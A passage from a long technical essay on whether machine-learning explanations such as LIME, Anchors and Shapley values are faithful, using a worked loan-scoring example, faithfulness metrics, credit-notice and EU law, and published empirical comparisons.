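| Rearrest, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Rearrest, COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures are less damaging to both methods than they look. LIME's top features aren't meant to guarantee the label. The researchers treated them as a rule and set the number to be selected. An Anchors rule is meant to have a precision of 95%, so a single exception doesn't refute it.

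In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues tested Anchors more fairly by measuring how many exceptions its rules had. They trained neural networks with weights of only 1 or −1 so that they could translate them into logical formulas. They then used a model counter to estimate how many inputs met each rule and how many of those got the expected label. Over 300 cases per dataset, Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99. The precision calculated from the counts was lower by 0.13 for online loans, 0.25 for rearrest and 0.34 for income. When the researchers counted only inputs that shared at least half of the instance's remaining features, the gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20.

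This gap may arise partly because the model counter gives every combination of values the same weight, including combinations that no real person has, while Anchors draws from real rows. On real test data, Ribeiro and colleagues measured an average precision between 93.4% and 99.7% for nine models. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) found that all the anchors in its tests exceeded the 95% threshold. An anchor is therefore a good guide to how the model treats people like those in the data, but an auditor looking for rare exceptions needs an exact method.

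On images, Bassan and colleagues found that only 25% of anchors for digits, 17% for traffic signs and 3% for everyday objects were sufficient to guarantee the classifier's prediction, even when the other pixels could change only slightly. The test is demanding because the verifier searches for the worst possible change, while Anchors samples random ones. But Anchors took about a second or less per image, while the exact method took minutes or hours.

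### A guarantor who doesn't matter

Exact reasons also led to criticism of Shapley values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) first compared the SHAP software's output with exact Shapley values. The numbers essentially never matched, and the feature rankings almost never did. Their exact values treat all inputs as equally common, so a different reference in the software could explain part of the mismatch. But their main objection is to the exact values themselves.

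They call a feature relevant to a decision if it appears in at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In the loan classifier, an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero value. When we explain the fourth-row applicant's label using population draws, high income gets +0.125, although high debt is the only sufficient reason for the refusal.

An irrelevant feature can even outrank a relevant one. A lender might approve high earners with low debt and low earners with a guarantor, and refuse everyone else. It would then refuse an applicant with a high income, high debt and a guarantor. The only sufficient reason for the refusal is "high income and high debt", because a guarantor makes no difference to a high earner.

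Huang and Marques-Silva use the same function with all inputs equally common, which gives the guarantor a value of 1/8 and the debt −3/8. Suppose instead that 20% of applicants have a high income, 20% have low debt and 50% have a guarantor, all independently. v(S) is the share of applicants the lender would approve, given the values of the features in S.

| Known about the applicant | Share approved |
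|---|---|
| nothing | 0.44 |
| high income | 0.2 |
| high debt | 0.4 |
| guarantor | 0.84 |
| high income, high debt | 0 |
| high income, guarantor | 0.2 |
| high debt, guarantor | 0.8 |
| all three | 0 |

The Shapley value of the guarantor is

1/3 × (0.84 − 0.44) + 1/6 × (0.2 − 0.2) + 1/6 × (0.8 − 0.4) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = 0.2

and that of the debt is

1/3 × (0.4 − 0.44) + 1/6 × (0 − 0.2) + 1/6 × (0.8 − 0.84) + 1/3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.12

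Income gets −0.52. The guarantor's value is larger in magnitude than the debt's, although only the debt mattered once the lender knew that the income was high. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals occur for functions with arbitrarily many yes/no features. It does not establish which kinds of function are prone to them.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that the calculation is correct but measures something different. If we know nothing else about an applicant, learning that they have a guarantor raises the chance of approval from 0.44 to 0.84. The Shapley value averages such changes over all states of knowledge, including those in which the income is still unknown. I find this reply convincing as a defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an applicant who reads the ranking as a list of what decided the case.

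A different reference can remove the problem. If we compare the applicant with an approved high earner who has low debt and no guarantor, the debt gets −1 and the other two features get 0. But if the reference is a low earner, the guarantor can get a nonzero value again.

Another correction keeps Shapley's formula but sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the label and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature then always gets zero, because adding it never makes an insufficient set sufficient. In the example, income and debt get 1/2 each. The new values no longer show whether a feature counted for or against approval, and they depend on every possible input, however rare.

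Huang and Marques-Silva propose a measure that is based on a list of all the sufficient reasons and also gives irrelevant features a score of zero. They acknowledge that it is hard to compute for complex models, and argue that any measure that respects relevance is unlikely to be fast to compute in general, even for some models whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute.

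## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

A classifier's accuracy is easy to check against the correct labels in the test data, but no dataset contains the correct explanation of what a model did. For an ordinary black box, nobody could write one without already knowing how the model made its decision.

Knowing the model completely doesn't give us a correct attribution to compare against either. The loan formula is known, yet methods that all calculate correctly give the top-row applicant's income 0.225, 0.3 or 0.6. Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of two such attributions is correct. But a definite claim about the model can be right or wrong. For example, one query can settle whether the score would fall by 0.6 without the high income. Faithfulness tests treat an explanation as a claim of this kind and check it.

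There are many metrics for faithfulness. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) counts nine in a single software library, Quantus.

### Attributions as predictions

Let s be the model's score for the label in question, such as the approval score, and let φ be the attributions. Infidelity, which Yeh and others proposed in 2019, treats φ as a forecast. The tester changes the instance x by a random amount I, uses the attributions to predict how far the score will fall, and squares the error:

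INFD = E[(φ₁I₁ + … + φ_d I_d − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Lower infidelity is better. Suppose the tester sets one of the top-row applicant's three features to 0, chosen at random. The score falls by 0.6, 0.6 or 0.2, depending on the feature. The attribution (0.6, 0.6, 0.2) matches these drops and has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) have 0.06. But if the tester sets a random set of features to 0, with all eight sets equally likely, the Shapley values do better, with 0.045 against 0.09. The first attribution does worse here because it predicts that removing both the high income and the low debt would lower the score by 1.2, when the score falls by only 0.6. The formula doesn't specify which changes to make, so which attribution has the lower infidelity depends on the tester's choice.

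Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and others (2020), is more lenient because it doesn't require the numbers to match. The tester removes random sets of n features and calculates the correlation between the fall in the score and the sum of the attributions for the removed features. These are the figures for the top-row applicant's Shapley values:

| Removed | Fall in score | Sum of Shapley values |
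|---|---|---|
| income | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| debt | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| late payments | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| income and debt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| income and late payments | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| debt and late payments | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The correlation is 1, the best possible result, when n = 1, but −1, the worst possible, when n = 2. Extreme values are easy to get here because three features give only three sets of either size, but the underlying problem is general, since a sum of attributions can't track a score in which features interact.

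### Deleting features and keeping them

Some explanations only pick out a set of features, such as the highlighted words in a review. Such a set R is called a rationale. DeYoung and others (2020) introduced two tests for rationales in text:

COMP = s(x) − s(x without R)

SUFF = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness (COMP), because deleting the words that mattered should lower the score, and low sufficiency (SUFF), because those words alone should keep the score up. We can apply both measures to the top-row applicant by setting removed features to 0 and limiting the explanation to one feature.

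| Rationale | Score without it | COMP | Score with it alone | SUFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| late payments | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Income is a better explanation than the payment record by comprehensiveness but a worse one by sufficiency. A high income helps only if debt is also low, so income appears to matter when all the other features are present but not when they are removed.

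The two tests still conflict when a rationale names two features. "Income and late payments" scores better on comprehensiveness, with 0.8 against 0.6 for "income and debt", even though the payment record never affects the label. "Income and debt" scores better on sufficiency, where lower is better, with 0.2 against 0.6. Rationales also have to be of equal length to be compared, because for this applicant naming all three features gives the best possible result on both tests.

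Deletion and insertion curves avoid fixing the length. The tester ranks the features by attribution, removes them one at a time from the top, and plots the score. A small area under this deletion curve is good. For the insertion curve, the tester starts with everything removed and restores the features in the same order, and a large area is good. Petsiuk and others (2018), who used both curves for images, set deleted pixels to zero but started insertion from a blurred copy of the picture. Samek and others (2017) replaced square regions of an image with random pixel values and averaged the falls in the score over L steps:

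AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] · Σ (s(x) − s(x without the top k regions)), for k = 0 to L

The two curves disagree about the top-row applicant as well. The areas below treat the whole sequence as having a width of 1.

| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Area (low is good) | Scores during insertion | Area (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, late payments | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.43 |
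| income, late payments, debt | 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.30 |
| late payments, income, debt | 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.37 |

The ranking with the best deletion curve has the worst insertion curve. Once income has been removed, removing the low debt changes nothing, so leaving debt until last improves the deletion curve. It worsens the insertion curve, because income needs to be combined with the low debt to have its effect.

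Tests also differ in whether the direction of a change matters. In the sickness example, a patient with a fever and a cough scores 2, and the score would rise to 5 without the cough. An explanation that names the cough therefore has a comprehensiveness of −3. Agarwal and others (2022) proposed a test called PGI, which adds random noise to the top-ranked features and measures the size of the change, regardless of direction. A test that ignores direction in this way would give the same explanation +3.

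All these tests have to replace the removed features with reference values, so they can query the model on inputs that could never occur. They also favour explanation methods that resemble them. For example, if a test removes one feature at a time, a method that does the same with the same reference values has an infidelity of zero by construction.

Pereira and colleagues also measure stability by changing the input slightly and recording how much the explanation changes, but a stable explanation may not be faithful.

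### Retraining the model or scrambling it

One response to the problem of unrealistic inputs is to let the model get used to them. In ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which Hooker and others introduced in 2019, the tester removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest for each instance, in both the training and the test data, and trains a new model on what is left. The result is

loss(t) = accuracy on the full data − accuracy after removing the top t% and retraining

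Removing the features that a good method ranks highest should lower accuracy more than removing features at random. Because accuracy is calculated over many instances, ROAR evaluates a method as a whole and can't check one applicant's explanation. It also tests a retrained model, which is the wrong one if the question is what the original model did. ROAR measures how much information about the answer was removed from the data. Suppose the original model uses feature A and ignores feature B, which always has the same value. "A was the reason" is true, but deleting A doesn't lower the retrained model's accuracy, because that model can learn to use B.

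Randomisation tests destroy what the model has learned and check whether its explanations change. Adebayo and others (2018) replaced a neural network's trained weights with random ones and compared the explanations before and after. If the explanations look alike, they can't depend much on the training. Other versions of the test shuffle the labels before training. Suppose somebody swaps the loan formula's two main coefficients, so that the score is 0.1 + 0.6L + 0.2·I·D. The top-row applicant's Shapley values change from (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.6), as they should. A fixed text about the importance of income would fail the test because it wouldn't change.

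Passing this test is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. If a program reversed the sign of every Shapley value or turned the model's weights into meaningless numbers, its output would also change after the swap. Pereira and colleagues left such tests out of their study of tabular data because they consider them more useful for deep networks.

The remaining option is to build a model whose workings are known. With a formula like the lender's, or the classifiers that Ribeiro and colleagues restricted to ten words, we know which features the model can use. Researchers can also plant a rule in the data and train an ordinary model on them, as Frye and colleagues did with their artificial outliers. This gives weaker evidence, because they know the rule behind the data but not the one the model learned. Knowing which features a model can use lets us catch a method that credits an unused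 one, but it doesn't settle how income and debt should share 0.6. A method that succeeds on a model simple enough to understand may also fail on a more complex one.

### Three choices in every comparison

If tests conflict on a formula with three features, better data won't make them agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show the extent of the conflict with a model that has four yes/no features and scores the instance at 20. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features as the rationale.

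| Attribution | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution wins one test. The model isn't a freak: adding a feature never lowers its score.

To locate the disagreement, Shanklin and colleagues write each test in one form:

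Faith(e) = A[ℓ(x, x′)], with x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and x′ is an altered input. Whoever designs a test chooses ν, which inputs to compare with the original; ℓ, what counts as a good response from the model; and A, how to combine the results. They rewrote eight published tests this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. These are five of the eight:

| Test | Altered inputs (ν) | Good response (ℓ) | Combination (A) |
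|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | random changes | the score falls by the predicted amount | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | n random features removed | larger falls go with larger attribution sums | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | the score falls | one comparison |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | the score stays high | one comparison |
| Insertion | top features restored in steps | the score is high | average |

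ROAR and the randomisation tests don't fit, because they alter the model.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but it can only be accurate if it makes a claim, and a rationale or an attribution doesn't state one. If a lender highlights "income", this could mean that approval depended on income or that income was enough for approval. For the top-row applicant, approval did depend on income, but income wasn't enough. An attribution of 0.3 could be a forecast of what happens if income changes, a share of the credit, or just a place in a ranking. We can only tell which claim an explanation makes from how it is used.

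Shanklin and colleagues consider two other reasons why the tests might disagree. The first is that the tests measure a single quantity imperfectly, so better tests would agree. The loan example rules this out, because every figure in it is exact. The second is that the tests' designers have different ideas of faithfulness, as people do of fairness. Shanklin and colleagues reject this because all eight tests judge explanations by the model's scores. This argument is weaker, because their framework allows only tests that do so. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal calculation does have a different idea of faithfulness. Two decision trees can give every applicant the same label by different paths, and comparing their outputs won't show which path the program took.

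For explanations of what a model does with its inputs, though, their advice to state the explanation's use before choosing a test is sound. They give the example of a letter from a bank.

### The letter to a refused applicant

US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit in an adverse action notice. This duty dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to be accurate and forbids leaving out any principal reason. It gives two example methods for finding those reasons, without prescribing one. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

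These examples suit traditional scorecards, which award points for each factor. The loan formula has no separate points for income and debt, but we can compare feature values instead. The applicants just above the pass mark of 0.5 score 0.7. They differ from the fourth-row applicant only in having low debt, so the notice to the fourth-row applicant would give debt as the only reason. If we instead compare this applicant with the average of all eight kinds, the notice would list both debt and late payments, because the applicant is worse than average on each by the same amount.

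Lenders must still give accurate reasons, although some of the surrounding rules have changed. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in circulars that this duty applies equally to lenders that use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circulars in 2025. In April 2026 it also removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, under which a lender could be liable for a policy that disadvantaged a protected group, even unintentionally. The duty to send notices, the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and the commentary on accurate reasons remain in place.

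Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, Nair and others (2022), proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant and the reference among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, so higher is worse.
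4. Name the k factors with the largest contributions.

This amounts to choosing the notice with the highest average Shapley contribution. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of equal length, it is also a faithfulness test. If Δ(D) is the fall in the score when the group of factors D takes the reference's values, the Shapley value of factor g is

φ_g = c · E[Δ(D) if D contains g, otherwise 0] + C

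where the average uses Kernel SHAP's weights and the constants c and C are the same for every factor. The top-row applicant's approval score shows how it works. All six groups have equal weight, c is 3 and C is −0.7. The average is 1/3 for income and 0.3 for late payments, which gives the familiar 0.3 and 0.2. Ranking notices by average contribution is therefore the same as ranking them by the correlation between Δ(D) and the share of the notice's reasons that D contains. A bank that adopts the procedure has chosen a version of faithfulness correlation, whether it meant to or not.

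To judge whether the test suits this letter, Shanklin and colleagues look at what the letter has to explain, what the rules require and what purposes it serves. All three suggest that the reference should be an approved profile close to the boundary. The letter explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, one of the commentary's examples uses people near the pass mark, and applicants are supposed to learn where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

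At our lender, if the top-row applicant is the reference, the fourth-row applicant's debt accounts for 0.6 of the shortfall and the late payments for 0.2, so a notice with two reasons would name both. If the reference is the 0.7 applicant instead, debt accounts for the whole shortfall and the notice would name only debt. The first notice could lead the applicant to work on their payment record, which can't change the decision.

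The purposes of the notice don't make clear how an explanation should treat joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two features, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. The table's other columns apply the logic of comprehensiveness and sufficiency to some possible notices.

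| Reasons named | Average Shapley value | Fall if the applicant corrects both | Rise caused by these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| short history, missed payments | 2.5 | 7 | 3 |
| short history, high credit use | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The bank's choice also does better on sufficiency, but worse than "short history and missed payments" on comprehensiveness. Leaving out credit use could seriously harm the applicant. If that figure is a clerical error, correcting it would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor would, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

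Ranking factors by what correcting each one alone would achieve isn't a safe replacement for Shapley values. When either of two bad factors is enough to trigger the same penalty, correcting only one doesn't remove it, so the letter would omit both. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A bank that uses Shapley values here should have to explain why shares of responsibility are what the applicant needs to know.

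### The European right to an explanation

European law is clearer about what an explanation should claim. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In Dun & Bradstreet (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this provision and suggested that a company could explain a decision by showing how different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is simple to test by changing the data and running the model again.

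The case also raised the question of who can check an explanation. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which didn't fit the refusal. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that, to verify this account, the customer needed the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice didn't adopt these requirements as the standard. But it held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to account for any difference between the result it reported and the one it used.

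A company can't refuse to share information just by citing trade secrets. If it believes the information contains secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court found that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian provision that normally denied access when a business secret was at stake. A court may therefore be able to test an explanation even when the applicant is unable to.

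The EU's AI Act adds a second right. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to be fully automated, unlike under the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

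It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, and the exceptions don't mention Article 86. But the amending regulation of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The same regulation exempts most systems already in use by that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private lender's existing credit model could remain exempt from Article 86 for years.

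The GDPR right doesn't depend on these dates. The European Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but those amendments were still under negotiation after the July changes, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For a fully automated refusal, the 2025 ruling is the firmer basis for demanding an explanation. If our lender tells the fourth-row applicant that low debt would have led to approval, a regulator with access to the model can check this with a single query.

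## How faithful are the explanations when they are tested?

A data scientist who doubts an explanation can run a second method on the same decision and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies who use such methods in their work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They called it a disagreement when the top features, their order or their signs differed, but not when only the numbers did, since LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales.

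Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign. For the fourth-row loan applicant, LIME with equal weights gives 0.3 to income, −0.3 to debt and −0.2 to late payments, while the Shapley values from population draws are 0.075, −0.225 and −0.1. LIME's top two features are income and debt, and the top two by Shapley value are debt and late payments. Only debt is in both pairs, so the feature agreement for k = 2 is 0.5.

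They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, the gradient times the input, and Integrated Gradients.

| Data and model | Explanations compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 features, neural network | all 15 pairs of methods | 10 pairs had negative rank correlations for some defendants |
| News sentences, recurrent neural network | top 11 words, all pairs | rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs |
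| Photographs divided into patches | LIME and Kernel SHAP | rank correlation of 0.90 |
| The same photographs, single pixels | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad | rank correlation of 0.001 |

Disagreement was also stronger on the German credit data, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has 7. The image patches were existing outlines of the objects in each photograph, so there were far fewer patches to rank than pixels or words.

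In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in 7%. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned which explanation fitted their intuition better. People who decide by intuition are choosing the more plausible explanation, which may not be the more faithful one.

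Later studies found large differences between explanations even when they used a single method. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports SHAP rankings for 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. Two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of cases, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. Three other closely related pairs swapped in 28% to 42% of cases. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models of different kinds can get different SHAP attributions even when their predictions agree. Patel kept the model fixed and sorted the values of one numerical feature into bins. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but up to 94% kept their class and still got substantially different SHAP values. The most important feature usually stayed the same.

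### Why agreement proves little

Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. As Sarpong and Commey stress, the methods compute different quantities. For the score 2a + b at a = 0.1 and b = 1, the gradient ranks a first because a has the larger weight, while the gradient times the input ranks b first because b contributed more to the score. The COMPAS results fit this distinction between sensitivity and contribution. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the gradient disagreed with both the gradient times the input and Integrated Gradients. A ranking that changes after retraining may also be correct, because the model itself has changed.

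Two explanations can also agree when both are misleading. With the narrow kernel, LIME gives the fourth-row applicant 0.12 for income, −0.48 for debt and −0.2 for late payments. The Shapley values from population draws have the same order and signs, so the two explanations agree perfectly on every measure that Krishna and colleagues proposed. Yet both wrongly count the irrelevant high income in the applicant's favour.

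*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how developers can train a model so that explanation methods disagree less about its decisions. This may make the explanations less confusing for users, but it doesn't establish that they are accurate.

### Networks with known rules

A better test compares explanations with a model whose rule is known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network shows one kind of behaviour. In one network, a second feature cancels the effect of the first, as a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. Most of the networks have ten features. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions, so lower is better.

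| Network's behaviour | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values by sampling | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.179 | 0.470 |
| One feature sets another's weight | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.128 |
| Logical AND | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.355 |
| Logical OR | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.064 | 0.352 |

All four methods explain the weighted sum correctly, but their results differ when features interact. Some of these differences may come from the answers Lee and colleagues scored the methods against, which they derived by setting features to a reference value, usually zero. A method that divides joint effects among features differently is scored as having an error even if its calculation is right.

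This can't explain the gap between the last two Shapley columns, because Kernel SHAP and the sampling method estimate the same quantity. Lee and colleagues attribute the poor results of LIME and Kernel SHAP to the linear models that both methods fit. For Kernel SHAP, too few queries seems a likelier cause, because its regression gives exact Shapley values for any classifier if it includes every subset of features, and ten features have only 1,024 subsets.

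The benchmark also exposed a bug in a widely used software library. The library's implementation of DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks, had an error of 62.9 on a test where a perfect method scores 0, because it applied one step of the calculation in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to 0.

### Five measures on 32 datasets

Most real models have no known correct explanations to compare against, so Pereira and colleagues used indirect measures in their May 2026 study. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of 32 tabular datasets, and explained selected predictions with LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation. Feature ablation omits one feature at a time, here by replacing it with its average.

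They sorted the models into ten groups by predictive performance. The table gives the range of the group averages for instances that all three models classified correctly. The faithfulness estimate compares attributions with how the prediction changes when features are altered, and its best possible value is 1. Selectivity, like a deletion curve, is based on removing features in order of importance. The two sensitivity measures test stability.

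| Measure | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Selectivity (low is good) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity (low is good) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity (low is good) | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.34 to 3.08 | 0.70 to 5.89 |

Pereira and colleagues point out that feature ablation's high faithfulness estimates are unsurprising because the test resembles the method. Its advantage almost disappears on selectivity, a measure that removes several features together. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* also found that faithfulness measures conflict on tabular classifiers.

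LIME had the worst faithfulness estimates but was much more stable than Kernel SHAP. LIME's poor estimates are probably partly due to its settings, because Pereira and colleagues used a very narrow kernel (width 0.1) and only 200 altered copies. Kernel SHAP also had only 200 queries per explanation. For a dataset with 100 features, that is two queries per feature, whereas Fumagalli and colleagues used roughly 100 per feature when they compared estimators. Much of Kernel SHAP's instability could therefore be sampling error. The study is good evidence about quick explanations with these settings, but weaker evidence about what the methods can achieve.

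The fifth measure, complexity, is higher when an explanation spreads importance over more features, and it correlated at 0.71 with the number of features in the dataset. Models with better predictive performance did not reliably have better explanations. LIME's faithfulness estimates tended to be lower for instances that all three models got wrong.

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, ran a smaller test on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar. They replaced the top-ranked features with their averages and measured the relative change in the prediction. Replacing SHAP's top three features changed a neural network's prediction by 16%, compared with less than 2% for LIME's top three. Their formula gives a score near 1 when the prediction hardly changes, so the result favours SHAP, although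 they interpret it as a success for LIME.

For boosted trees, replacing three of the 83 features changed the prediction by 38%, and so did replacing 82. The paper attributes this to the model's extreme confidence. The same result would occur if the model relied on very few features and both methods ranked those among the top three. Comparing the methods with random rankings would have helped to decide between these interpretations.

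### Features inside a language model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions on features that a language model computes internally. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once and many of which people can interpret. This one produced 32,768 features.

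The experiment, from October 2026, had three stages:

1. Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative.
2. Use SHAP and other methods to explain the probe's predictions, and average the attributions over 2,000 sentences.
3. Change 116 of the features one at a time inside the language model, and record how its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changes.

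The table shows the rank correlations between the explanations and the measured changes. An asterisk marks correlations that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Explanation | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, neural-network probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
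| Integrated Gradients, neural-network probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |

SHAP moderately predicted the size of an effect but not its direction. The probe's raw weights, which require no extra computation, predicted direction much better. For the neural-network probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient times the input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than they did with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no substitute for an intervention.

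The failure on direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions tested the language model. If the two use a feature differently, even a perfect explanation of the probe will fail the test.

Averaging causes a second problem. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean in the 2,000 sentences and its mean in 100 reference sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference and its sign are mostly due to chance. The average attribution therefore loses the information about direction that the weight contained.

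Attributions for single sentences avoid this cancellation. Among the features active in a sentence, SHAP's correlation with the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. Both correlations are weak, though higher than the −0.31 and −0.44 that the averages gave on the same features.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed. When they added a clause that expressed a sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, it did so only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, even though 77% of the deletions had moved the language model's output in the expected direction. Attributions for the edited sentence apparently reflect the influence of something present much better than that of something missing.

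### Retrained and scrambled networks

Earlier tests mostly concerned gradient explanations of image networks. In 2019, Hooker and others published results from ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features and retrains the model. For several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, removing the top-ranked pixels hurt the retrained network's performance no more than removing random pixels did. Only certain methods that combine many noisy maps did better. Krishna and colleagues object that people often need explanations of models they can't retrain, and that a retrained network may not rely on the same information as the original.

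Some popular methods failed the randomisation test that Adebayo and others introduced in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not depend on what the network had learned, even though both methods did well on other measures. Guided backpropagation traces the score back to the pixels but discards negative signals on the way, and Guided Grad-CAM builds on it.

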